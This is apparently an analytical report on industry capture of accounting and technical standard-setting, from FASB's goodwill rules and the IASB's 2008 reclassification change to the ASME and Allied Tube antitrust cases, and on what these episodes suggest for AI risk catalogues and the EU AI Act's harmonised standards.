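The SEC thought companies were abusing pooling. In September 1999 FASB proposed to abolish it and to make buyers deduct all goodwill from profit within 20 years. About 60% of the companies that wrote to FASB opposed abolition. Both houses of Congress held hearings in early 2000. That October, thirteen senators asked FASB to hold off, and House members introduced a bill to block the change.

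At a FASB meeting in May 2000, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three large audit firms suggested that companies should stop making the annual deduction and record a loss only when goodwill had lost value, which accountants call impairment. Cisco, Merrill Lynch and others made a similar case to FASB in September. Ramanna's 2015 article treats the May meeting as an example of experts working unopposed, but his earlier thesis also lists an attendee from Columbia Business School, who was apparently on the same side as the banks and audit firms.

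FASB published a revised proposal in February 2001 and the final standards in June. The standards abolished pooling, as FASB had always intended. But under the new goodwill standard, SFAS 142, companies no longer had to deduct goodwill every year and instead tested it for impairment in two steps.

Suppose a division has a book value, the value recorded in the accounts, of $120 million, of which $40 million is goodwill. If managers estimate that the whole division is worth $130 million, the test ends and the company records no loss, even if the business it bought has failed and all the value now comes from the division's older products. If they estimate $110 million, they subtract the current value of the division's other assets, net of debts, to find the value of the goodwill. If they estimate those net assets at $85 million, the goodwill is worth $25 million and the company records a loss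 of $15 million. If they estimate $75 million, the loss is only $5 million. Managers supply all these estimates, and outsiders can rarely check them.

Ramanna looked for evidence that companies that had defended pooling helped bring about this result. He identified 43 members of Congress who pressed FASB over pooling, and traced donations to members from the political committees of companies and industry associations that had lobbied on the first proposal. Supporters of pooling supplied an average of 13.4% of the committee money received by the 43, compared with 8.9% for other members. The link remained when he controlled for members' ideology and their seats on congressional committees. He does not claim that the money bought their support, since companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

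Ramanna then studied the letters on the revised proposal. Some companies wanted to keep the annual deduction, some supported FASB's draft of the impairment test, and about a third asked for a test that relied more on book values. Ramanna considers this last test the closest to the final rule. Of the 31 companies that had defended pooling and then wrote again, 18 supported this test, compared with eight of the 21 that had opposed pooling. In his main analysis of 115 companies, those with more and larger divisions were also more likely to support it. Such companies have more choice over where to put goodwill, and can place it in a division valuable enough to hide a loss.

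The evidence on motive is suggestive but not conclusive. Douglas Skinner, in *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"*, doubts that companies wanted the test to manipulate their accounts and offers "a more benign explanation", that many people disliked the annual deduction simply because the number of years was arbitrary. Ramanna accepts that this may also have been a motive, but argues that it can't explain why companies with more freedom to manage the test's result supported it more. He also can't rule out that FASB offered the test in exchange for abolishing pooling.

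The final rule was also a mixture. FASB took the first step of the test from the companies' letters and kept the calculation in its own draft for the second. In 2017 it dropped the second step, so a company now records the whole gap between a division's book value and its estimated value as a loss, $10 million in the example. A third of the companies had asked for the same arithmetic in 2001. That doesn't make the later change capture, because FASB had good reasons to want a cheaper test and the new calculation can produce a larger loss.

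Companies' later behaviour is better evidence that the discretion mattered. Ramanna and Watts (2011), in *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment*, studied companies whose low market values suggested that their goodwill had lost value. Only 31% recorded a loss, and companies were less likely to do so when it might affect the chief executive's bonus. The market can temporarily undervalue a company, so some of the other 69% may have been right to wait.

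Ramanna's example of Cisco is less convincing. He points out that Cisco lost nearly 70% of its market value in 2000 and 2001 but had recorded no substantial goodwill loss by 2013, when it had almost $22 billion of goodwill. But much of that goodwill came from acquisitions made after the fall, and Cisco's market value stayed well above its book value, so the rule would not normally have required it to record a loss.

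### The IASB's six days in October 2008

IAS 39, the international standard on financial instruments, required banks to report assets held for trading at current market value, so a fall in price reduced profit at once. Banks could report most ordinary loans at cost, less any amount they did not expect to recover, but they could not move an asset out of the trading group to avoid reporting a fall in its price. American banks could do so in rare circumstances.

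When markets froze in autumn 2008, European banks and governments wanted the same freedom as their American competitors. They argued that the difference gave the Americans an unfair advantage and that prices in a panic were a poor guide to what an asset would eventually pay. Investor groups worried that banks would use the change to hide losses. On 7 October EU finance ministers called for action, and the European Commission was ready to remove parts of IAS 39 for European companies if the IASB did not act.

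The IASB changed the standard on 13 October without asking the public for comments. The change let banks move certain assets out of the trading group. Banks that did so before November could use prices from as far back as 1 July, before the worst of the falls. The EU adopted the change two days later. Deutsche Bank used it to avoid €845 million of write-downs in the third quarter and reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million instead of a loss.

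Fiechter (2011), in *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, examined 219 European banks and found that about a third used the option to reclassify financial assets. On average, those banks avoided substantial losses and reported higher profits and more regulatory capital, the cushion that supervisors require banks to hold. That may have helped calm depositors, but it also made the weakest banks harder to recognise when investors particularly needed to identify them.

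The IASB gave in to governments, so calling this capture requires showing that banks were behind the governments' demand. Bank lobbying certainly contributed, but finance ministers had their own reasons to fear a bank collapse. The IASB's trustees later decided that the board could shorten a public consultation in an emergency but not skip it. The IASB also replaced IAS 39 with IFRS 9, which has applied since 2018 and makes banks recognise expected loan losses earlier.

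FASB eased its rules on market values in April 2009, three weeks after members of a House subcommittee had threatened to legislate. Ramanna's idea of a thin political market doesn't fit any of these episodes perfectly. It works best for the technical design of the goodwill test, which few people outside the companies and audit firms followed. Stock options, by contrast, were front-page news in 1994, and the publicity helped the companies because they could mobilise employees and politicians while investors were still divided. Public attention seems to protect investors only when somebody is ready to argue for them.

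### What studies of letters and board members show

Famous disputes may give a misleading picture of the many standards that nobody fights over. Gipper, Lombardi and Skinner (2013), in *The politics of accounting standard-setting*, review the research on FASB and accept that politics "sometimes plays a first-order role". Researchers have mostly tried to find out how often by studying the letters that companies and others send in response to draft standards.

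The early studies explained why companies write to standard setters. In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) examined 53 companies' submissions on a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Size was the best predictor of a company's position. Large companies were more likely to support the change if it would lower their reported profits, perhaps because high profits attract the attention of regulators and tax authorities. This shows that companies write in their own interest, but their letters may have no effect on the standard.

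Later researchers compared letters with outcomes and reached different conclusions. In *Powerful Players*, Cortese, Irvine and Kaidonis (2010) studied IFRS 6, an international standard for mining and oil companies. If an oil company drills ten wells and finds oil in one, it can either record the cost of all ten as an asset or deduct the cost of the nine failures from profit immediately. The IASB's predecessor had favoured something close to the second method in a discussion paper, but IFRS 6 let companies keep their existing method. Cortese and colleagues read the letters on the discussion paper, traced the links between the respondents, and concluded that large companies and their allies had captured the process.

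In *Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, Giner and Arce (2012) found much weaker influence. They analysed more than 500 letters on the three consultation documents that led to the IASB's 2004 rule on stock options. Preparers and pay consultants were the main opponents, but no group dominated the result, and the IASB kept its central requirement that companies deduct the cost of the options from profit.

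The two studies are compatible. The IASB could defend the options rule with a clear principle, had support from investors, and was acting just after Enron. Few people outside the oil and mining industries had a reason to learn how companies account for dry wells. But each study covers a single standard, and researchers choose standards that look interesting, so neither shows how often preparers get their way.

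Letters are also an incomplete record, because a company that persuades the board before a draft comes out has no need to write one. A count of letters would miss the 2000 meetings on goodwill. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli tried to fill this gap by surveying companies. Wins are also hard to count, since a company may lose on ten small points but get the one change that saves it money.

Industry can also influence a board through the choice of its members. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, matched 149 FASB proposals from 1973 to 2007 with the backgrounds of the 39 board members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in that period. They used 908 letters from the largest audit firms to judge whether each proposal would make accounts more relevant to decisions or less reliable, giving more weight to concerns that appeared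 earlier in a letter.

Proposals tended to look more relevant but less reliable when more FASB members had worked in investment banking or investment management, partly because these members favoured current-value estimates like those SFAS 142 requires. A background in auditing made no clear difference. Members who had donated to the Democratic Party seemed to have the opposite effect from members with financial backgrounds, but this disappeared when Allen and Ramanna took those backgrounds into account.

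The measure is rough. Two research assistants graded the proposals by hand, and their grades for lost reliability had a correlation of only 0.34 with the scores from the letters. Allen and Ramanna found that the results held when they left out any one board member. They could not tell whether financiers acted on their own beliefs or whether the growing financial industry had gotten sympathetic people appointed. Someone assessing a board may find a similar effect on the rules either way.

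FASB still draws members from preparers. In November 2026 its trustees appointed Brent Woodford, a Disney executive (Umesh, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*, 2026). A board needs some members who know how a large company closes its books, and one appointment is no sign of capture. A steady shift in members' backgrounds over ten years, like the shift towards finance that Allen and Ramanna found, would be more informative.

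### How auditors lost the power to regulate themselves

Until 2002, American auditors largely wrote and enforced their own rules. Their professional association set audit standards, and large firms inspected one another. The Public Oversight Board monitored the inspections, but the profession paid for it. In 2000, the association refused to pay for the board's planned reviews of whether audit firms were independent of their clients.

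Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just passed an inspection by a competitor, Deloitte. A Senate committee approved a reform bill in June 2002, but its chances in the full Senate were uncertain until WorldCom admitted a week later that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate then passed the bill 97 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

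Critics had been pointing out the weaknesses of self-regulation for years, but Congress acted only after many people had lost savings or jobs, the losses were easy to count, and the inspections had visibly failed. It took rule-writing and inspections away from the auditors and gave them to a new body, the PCAOB, whose members the SEC appoints. Congress also changed how FASB was funded but let it keep writing accounting rules, even though Enron had hidden debts by exploiting gaps in them.

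In 2003 the PCAOB also adopted the auditing profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, including one on auditing current-value estimates. Ramanna argues that this standard protects auditors from liability if they follow a set procedure. By his account, Ernst & Young did not resist the use of such estimates for goodwill in 2001, but when shareholders later sued it over a client's goodwill, it argued in court that the estimates were "inherently judgmental". A private rule-writer's standards may therefore remain in force for some time after a legislature replaces it.

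The PCAOB's position is weaker in 2026 than it was a few years ago. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have moved its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC has since removed four of the five board members. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, the fee that funds the PCAOB fell by more, from $375.9 million to $306 million, and it planned to cut staff from 864 to 817.

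In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins called the budget a first step in returning the PCAOB to its "core mission". King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes his remark that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. Companies cannot refuse to pay the fee, which supports his comparison but also means they can't threaten to withdraw their money when they dislike an inspection.

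Some of the changes affect who represents investors. In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). The PCAOB also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). On 2 November the SEC approved an amended version of the quality-control standard, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026).

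The PCAOB still enforces its rules. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) describes how it reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one of them named "super intelligence". But the compulsory fee has protected the PCAOB better from the audit firms than from changes of government.

FASB's fee also comes from the 2002 Act, and the SEC must review it each year. GASB, its sister board for state and local governments, receives a separate fee from the securities industry. A group called Truth in Accounting complained to the SEC in June 2026 about that fee and GASB's broader role, according to *Why critics say 'unfair' GASB fee warrants revisiting* (O'Donnell, 2026). The IASB cannot tax anyone, so it relies on each country or donor to keep paying. Industry consortia such as FINOS and the Frontier Model Forum are funded by members' fees, which makes them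 more like FASB before 2002 than FASB today.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Accounting standards have an agreed main purpose, which is to help investors make decisions. People disagree about which rule does this best, but critics can judge a rule against that purpose. AI catalogues have to account for the interests of borrowers, patients, workers, writers and the buyers of AI systems, which often conflict. Requiring a bank to keep detailed records of a chatbot's conversations, for example, might help an auditor but harm a customer's privacy.

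Errors in accounts also tend to come out eventually, because a company runs out of cash or has to correct its figures. An AI system can wrongly reject loan applicants for years without any comparable event. A dramatic failure is more likely than gradual harm to cause a scandal like WorldCom, with a known sum and a list of victims. If legislators wait for a scandal before they take control of a private catalogue, they may never act on the kinds of harm that industry catalogues most often omit.

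Outside expertise may be easier to find in AI than in accounting. University researchers and government institutes can test a model if they have access to it, whereas an accounting professor cannot audit Cisco. Developers still know things that outsiders do not, such as how they trained the model and how customers use it. AI is also a prominent political subject, but that doesn't mean many people read the control objectives for a bank's suppliers.

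The largest difference between accounting and AI standards is that companies preparing accounts face organised investors with billions of dollars at stake. Pension funds and analysts have money, expert staff, and often the right to sue over false accounts, but they still lost to the companies on stock options in 1995 and on IAS 39 in 2008. A consumer charity with two staff is unlikely to do better in an AI consortium's weekly meetings.

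Several groups could play part of the investors' role for AI:

- Banks and hospitals that buy AI systems have expertise and bargaining power, and they want honest information from vendors much as investors want it from companies. They have less reason to press for rules that protect their own customers or patients from them.
- Insurers lose money when AI causes harm that their policies cover, so they have a reason to study the risks. They have little reason to care about harm for which nobody is liable.
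- Trade unions and civil rights groups represent some of the people affected, but they have fewer technical staff and many other issues to deal with.
- State attorneys general can investigate and sue, though usually after the harm has happened.

None of them has a strong reason to cover environmental damage or the concentration of power in a few AI companies. A bank reading a FINOS entry on suppliers can rely to some extent on the conflict between banks and vendors to limit bias. A regulator reading an entry on how banks treat borrowers can't rely on such a conflict unless someone has paid for an expert to represent the borrowers.

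Ramanna's *Thin Political Markets in Accounting and Beyond* describes business leaders as both the source of capture and "the only realistic prospect for solution", because they have the relevant knowledge. The stock option dispute gives some reason to doubt this. That knowledge was much the same in 2004 as in 1994, and many of the same companies still opposed the rule, but by 2004 large investors were asking for it.

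## Whose interests prevailed in technical standards

Technical standards often set companies against each other, rather than against investors as accounting standards mostly do, because the text can determine whose product customers can buy. An AI catalogue could do this too if a control described a safeguard that only one vendor sells. Two lawsuits that reached the US Supreme Court show how companies have used standards against a competitor and how far American law stops them.

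### A letter about boilers

The first case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). A heating boiler can explode if its water runs low, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) requires a device that cuts off the fuel in time. ASME is a non-profit professional society. Its code is advisory, but 46 states had adopted it into law.

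McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 its competitor Hydrolevel, which sold a version with a time delay, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer.

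James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed such questions to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who could answer alone if he called his reply "unofficial". Hardin therefore answered a letter he had helped write, and an ASME employee signed the reply without checking it.

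Hardin wrote that with a time delay there could be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. But a device placed high enough on the boiler can stop the fuel in time even with a delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

James was chairing the subcommittee by the time Hydrolevel complained in 1972. ASME replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. ASME later investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's part in the first letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold its assets, other than the lawsuit, for salvage value.

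The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law. It ruled that a standards body is liable when someone who appears to speak for it breaks that law, whether or not the body approved the scheme or stood to gain from it. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its committees, and that if it were liable only for what it had approved, it would have an incentive not to look for misconduct. Three dissenting justices noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. They thought it unfair to expose a non-profit body to triple damages over one dishonest answer.

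Catalogues of AI risk controls also need interpreting. A bank might ask a consortium whether a vendor's filter satisfies a particular control, and a short reply could decide the sale. Anyone who checks who wrote a catalogue should also find out who answers questions about it and whether a second person reviews the answers.

### A vote on plastic conduit

The second case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), began at a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the Code with little or no change. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the Code affected the industry even where it was not law, because many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not follow it and testing laboratories would not normally list a product that did not meet it.

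Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building. Almost all of it was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began selling a plastic version and asked the Association to add it to the Code. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies and sales agents to pack that meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the Association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel group paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke in the debate.

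The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, only 164 other people opposed it. The Association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, saying the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

The steel companies had a safety argument, since there was scientific concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury accepted that Allied had acted partly because it believed the product was unsafe. The Association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 Code and for all buildings in the 1987 Code.

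American antitrust law protects companies that lobby the government, even if they want to hurt a competitor. Allied argued that this protection applied because so many governments copied the Code. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the Association had no official authority and some of the people voting stood to profit from the result. But the ruling covered only the harm that the Code did in the market by itself, not the harm done by laws that adopted it, and the Court did not set out a general test for when packing a meeting is illegal.

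| What a company does | Position after the two decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Lets an employee with a stake in the result sit on a committee | Lawful in itself |
| Gives a committee accurate evidence against a competitor's product | Lawful |
| Lobbies a legislature to ban the product | Protected, even if the motive is selfish |
| Secretly arranges an official interpretation that hurts a competitor | Can break antitrust law, and the standards body can be liable too |
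| Fills a meeting with paid voters to exclude a competitor | No protection as lobbying; illegal if it unreasonably restrains trade |

Engineers' own ethical guidance is close to the position in the table's first row. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends members who have an interest in the outcome, as long as the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and works in good faith.

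Both decisions mainly help competitors, who can point to lost sales. If every vendor in an AI consortium wanted to leave out an expensive safeguard, no competitor would lose a customer, and a member of the public harmed years later would find it hard to bring a similar case. Competition law does cover some such agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large car makers for agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and they settled. But an omission from a catalogue is harder to challenge, because the drafters can say they simply disagreed about what was practical.

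### How commercial stakes slow a committee down

Lawsuits show the worst behaviour. The best quantitative evidence on ordinary committees comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The chair of each IETF working group decides whether its members have reached "rough consensus". IETF participants came largely from academia and government at first, but about half were from the private sector in 1993 and over 80% were by 2001.

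In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) examined whether working groups with more commercial participants took longer to agree. He measured commercial participation by what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of commercial addresses on each group's mailing list. But commercially important technology might also be more complicated, which would cause delay even without conflict over money.

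To test whether technical difficulty explained the delays, Simcoe compared endorsed standards with technical ideas that the IETF publishes but does not endorse. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. If commercial participation delayed only the endorsed standards, technical difficulty would be a less likely explanation.

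He analysed 2,601 proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003. On average, a standard took 774 days and an unendorsed document took 595. In his main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, relative to unendorsed documents. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 5.4 to 12.3 days. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, so the main estimate implies roughly eight months of extra delay. The effect was larger for standards close to the user, such as those for applications, where companies were bringing out new products.

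Standards with an academic or non-profit author were delayed about five months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A large company can offer a patent licence, or give way in one committee in return for support in another. A consumer group in an AI consortium would also be less able to make concessions, since it has no patents and probably sits on only one committee.

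Delay does not prove capture. In Simcoe's own model, some delay is useful because the technology improves while people argue. Companies also usually want some internet standard because their products have to work together, so they all lose something when the committee is slow. But a vendor that would have to pay for a safety control may be happy without one. The IETF data cannot show how often that happens, but they suggest that a committee takes longer once its members have money at stake.

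### Why the first draft matters more than the vote

The vote decided the result in Allied Tube, but this is unusual. In ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each country has one vote near the end of the process. Büthe and Mattli (2010) explain in *Standards for global markets* that participants settle a standard's scope and basic principles much earlier, then fill in the details. Participants normally cannot reopen a question settled at an earlier stage unless the members reject the whole draft.

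ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and a committee can overrule an objection made without a technical reason. So whoever writes the first draft chooses the approach, and anyone who disagrees later needs the expertise to show what is wrong with it. By the final vote, most of the choices that affect a company's costs are already in the text.

Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts in 2001 and 2002. They received 1,385 responses from companies in five industries, including chemicals, steel and medical devices, in the United States and four European countries. Asked what made it possible to influence a standard, 73% of American companies and 79% of European ones rated early involvement as important or very important. No other factor was rated nearly as highly. Few companies regularly asked their government for help.

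A company can get involved early only if it hears about the work early. More than 11% of the European companies typically heard of a new standard during preliminary planning, compared with under 7% of the American ones. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a company can affect the content, the figures were 83% and just under 70%. Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how standards bodies are organised. A European country usually has one national body, which has good reason to pass news on, while the United States has hundreds of competing bodies that treat early news as a benefit for paying members.

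The survey is limited because the companies reported on their own influence and all of them were manufacturers, so their answers can indicate which companies win but not whether the public loses. Still, about 30% of the American manufacturers typically learned of a standard too late to change it. A tenants' association or small credit union would probably miss that chance more often. FINOS members got the same kind of head start from months of members-only drafting.

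Companies can also prepare a draft elsewhere before bringing it to the standards body. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, studied 3GPP, the partnership that sets technical specifications for mobile phone networks. In 2000 it had more than 300 members, and a proposal for a new feature needed support from at least four. Members started work on 363 features that year, but only 58 companies supported any of them.

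The most active companies also belonged to many smaller industry groups. Leiponen lists 35 wireless organisations that Motorola belonged to in 2002, including 3GPP itself. Taking part in one such group could cost millions of dollars a year in fees, travel and staff time, but it let a company agree on a proposal with its allies before the rest of 3GPP saw it. These early agreements made 3GPP faster. However, by the time a proposal reached 3GPP, opponents might have found it hard to gather support for starting again.

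In the 2005 study, companies with more of these outside connections had more influence inside 3GPP, but that could have been because influential companies join more groups. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, therefore looked at what happened after a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian companies changed the companies' connections. Joining consortia increased a company's contributions to new specifications, and contacts made there helped it get changes made to specifications already under way. She advises policymakers to keep consortia open and their fees affordable for small companies.

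Participation in 3GPP was still very uneven two decades later. In an October 2023 count published by PYMNTS (2024), no company outside the top six had made more than 3% of written contributions, and over 300 members had made none. Some of those members may have joined only to learn about upcoming standards, so their lack of contributions does not show that anyone excluded them.

None of these studies measures the effect of a first draft separately from the expertise and money of the company that wrote it. Weiss and Sirbu came closest in a 1990 study, reviewed by Leiponen, which found that committees were more likely to choose a technology if its sponsors were large and submitted more written contributions. Technical superiority made no significant difference. A seat and a vote therefore give little influence to a consumer group that cannot also pay someone to write text, including on the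 European committee drafting standards for the EU AI Act.

### The boiler code's safety record

The code that McDonnell & Miller misused also helped make boilers safer. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, 159 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, the year ASME began, and more than 2,000 in its first ten years. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least two in every thousand exploded in a typical year. In March 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117.

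Massachusetts then adopted rules on boilers, and ASME produced the first edition of its national code in 1914. Some boiler makers objected to limits on steam pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Manufacturers nevertheless helped write the code, as did users. ASME reports that 49 states and every Canadian province later made parts of it law.

Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports that the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counted 2,686 accidents in 2000, 24% more than in 1999. That total can't be compared directly with the 159 explosions of 1880, because it covers accidents in general, not just explosions, and includes water heaters and unfired pressure vessels.

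Deaths are easier to compare. The inspectors attributed seven deaths in 2000 to burner failure and one to faulty design or fabrication, and had not explained another six. The code mainly governs design and fabrication, but most of the accidents came from operator error or poor maintenance, which a rule for manufacturers can do less to prevent.

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", and a year with only one death from bad design or manufacture supports that. But after 1905 steel and welding also improved, electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, and states sent inspectors. Comparing accident rates in states that adopted the code early and late would help to separate its effect from the effects of these other changes. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to conclude that the code reduced deaths, but not to say by how many.

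### Which AI risks resemble a boiler

A committee of engineers and manufacturers moved towards safety in boiler standards because failures were impossible to hide, insurers paid for much of the damage, and inspectors could test the boilers.

Insurers played a large part in boiler standards. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamship *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,500 people died. It inspected the boilers it insured, because each explosion it prevented saved it money. But an insurer's interest in safe boilers does not make its employees neutral between the companies that sell safety devices. Hardin worked for Hartford when he answered the letter about Hydrolevel.

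Boilers are also easier to test than most AI systems. An inspector can fill a boiler with water, pump the pressure above its normal level and look for leaks. The result stays useful for some time because the boiler changes slowly. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier can retrain it the week after a test. Version pinning at least lets a bank keep using the model it tested.

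The table compares some AI risks with boilers on these three features. The entries are judgements.

| AI risk | Can people see the failure? | Does someone with influence pay? | Can someone test for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A supplier changes a model without notice | Often, if staff compare outputs | Yes, the business customer | Yes |
| Attackers steal customer data through an AI system | Usually, though sometimes late | Yes, the company and perhaps its insurer | Partly, since new attacks keep appearing |
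| A chatbot gives a customer false information | Sometimes | Sometimes | Partly |
| A lender's model discriminates | Rarely in a single case | Only if someone proves it | Yes, with access to the lender's data |
| AI reduces wages or concentrates power | Only gradually, and the cause is disputable | No | No |

The first two risks are the most like those posed by boilers, and industry catalogues cover them well. Companies that buy AI lose money from both, so they have a reason to demand good controls. A consortium has no test to write down for the risks to wages or from the concentration of power, and none of its members suffers the loss.

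Insurers may do less to improve standards for AI than they did for boilers. Since 2025 some insurers have been adding AI exclusions to ordinary business policies, which leaves them little reason to press for better standards. This could change if courts made companies pay for more of the harm AI causes and the companies then wanted cover.

Discrimination in lending is less visible than a boiler explosion, but lenders can test for it. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the model treats a whole group unfairly. The lender can compare approval and error rates across thousands of applicants, if it keeps the records and the law lets it use the necessary data. A catalogue could therefore require this test to help reveal discrimination. But the results could expose the lender to lawsuits, so a consortium of lenders may be reluctant to write that requirement unless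 a regulator asks for it.

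## How the EU relies on private bodies for AI Act standards

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a private standard can give a company a legal advantage only after a public authority has approved the standard. Nevada, by contrast, required businesses to follow whatever version of the payment card industry's standard was current. The EU's approach gives officials a chance to catch a standard that favours the companies that wrote it, and they have already turned down one such text.

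The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Legislators wrote these rules in general terms. A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level and use data that is sufficiently representative. The Act doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable or how to measure it, and leaves much of that detail to harmonised standards. Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as the flammability of toys. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who found that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights.

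### From a request to a legal presumption

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission left out ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, reportedly because officials thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it.

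The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each runs a "mirror committee" on AI and appoints experts to JTC 21's working groups. The experts, who speak for themselves or their employers, write the drafts, and the national bodies vote on them.

| Step | Who decides | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The Commission | The request |
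| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups, by consensus | A list of projects, but no minutes or list of members |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which also collect comments | The draft |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | The finished standard, usually for a fee |
| Assessment | The Commission | The checklist of criteria |
| Citation in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws | The Commission | The decision, and the standard itself on request |
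| Objection by a member state or the European Parliament | The Commission, which can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation | The decision |

Citation creates a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 17 of the Act requires it to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. If the company follows the cited standard on quality management, EN 18286, an authority that thinks its procedures are inadequate has to show why. The company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show by other means that it complies.

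Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition from a distance, a provider can choose self-assessment only if it fully applies the harmonised standards; otherwise it needs an outside assessor. How the standards are drafted can therefore affect who checks a product as well as what they check.

JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to regulate process more than outcomes, which can make outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who has long taken part in standard-setting, gave the example of a rule that lists steps for finding and reducing bias in data. A company could complete every step "and then the harm may still be there".

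### Two judgments on the status of private standards

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on the legal consequences of a private body writing a text with this effect. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The building cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The builder sued over the quality of the stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret the harmonised standard for such material.

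In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it and nobody has to follow it. It noted that the Commission requests these standards, must subject the work to "detailed monitoring", and decides whether to publish the reference. But the standard did not settle the builder's claim, because the court said the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was good enough under a contract of sale.

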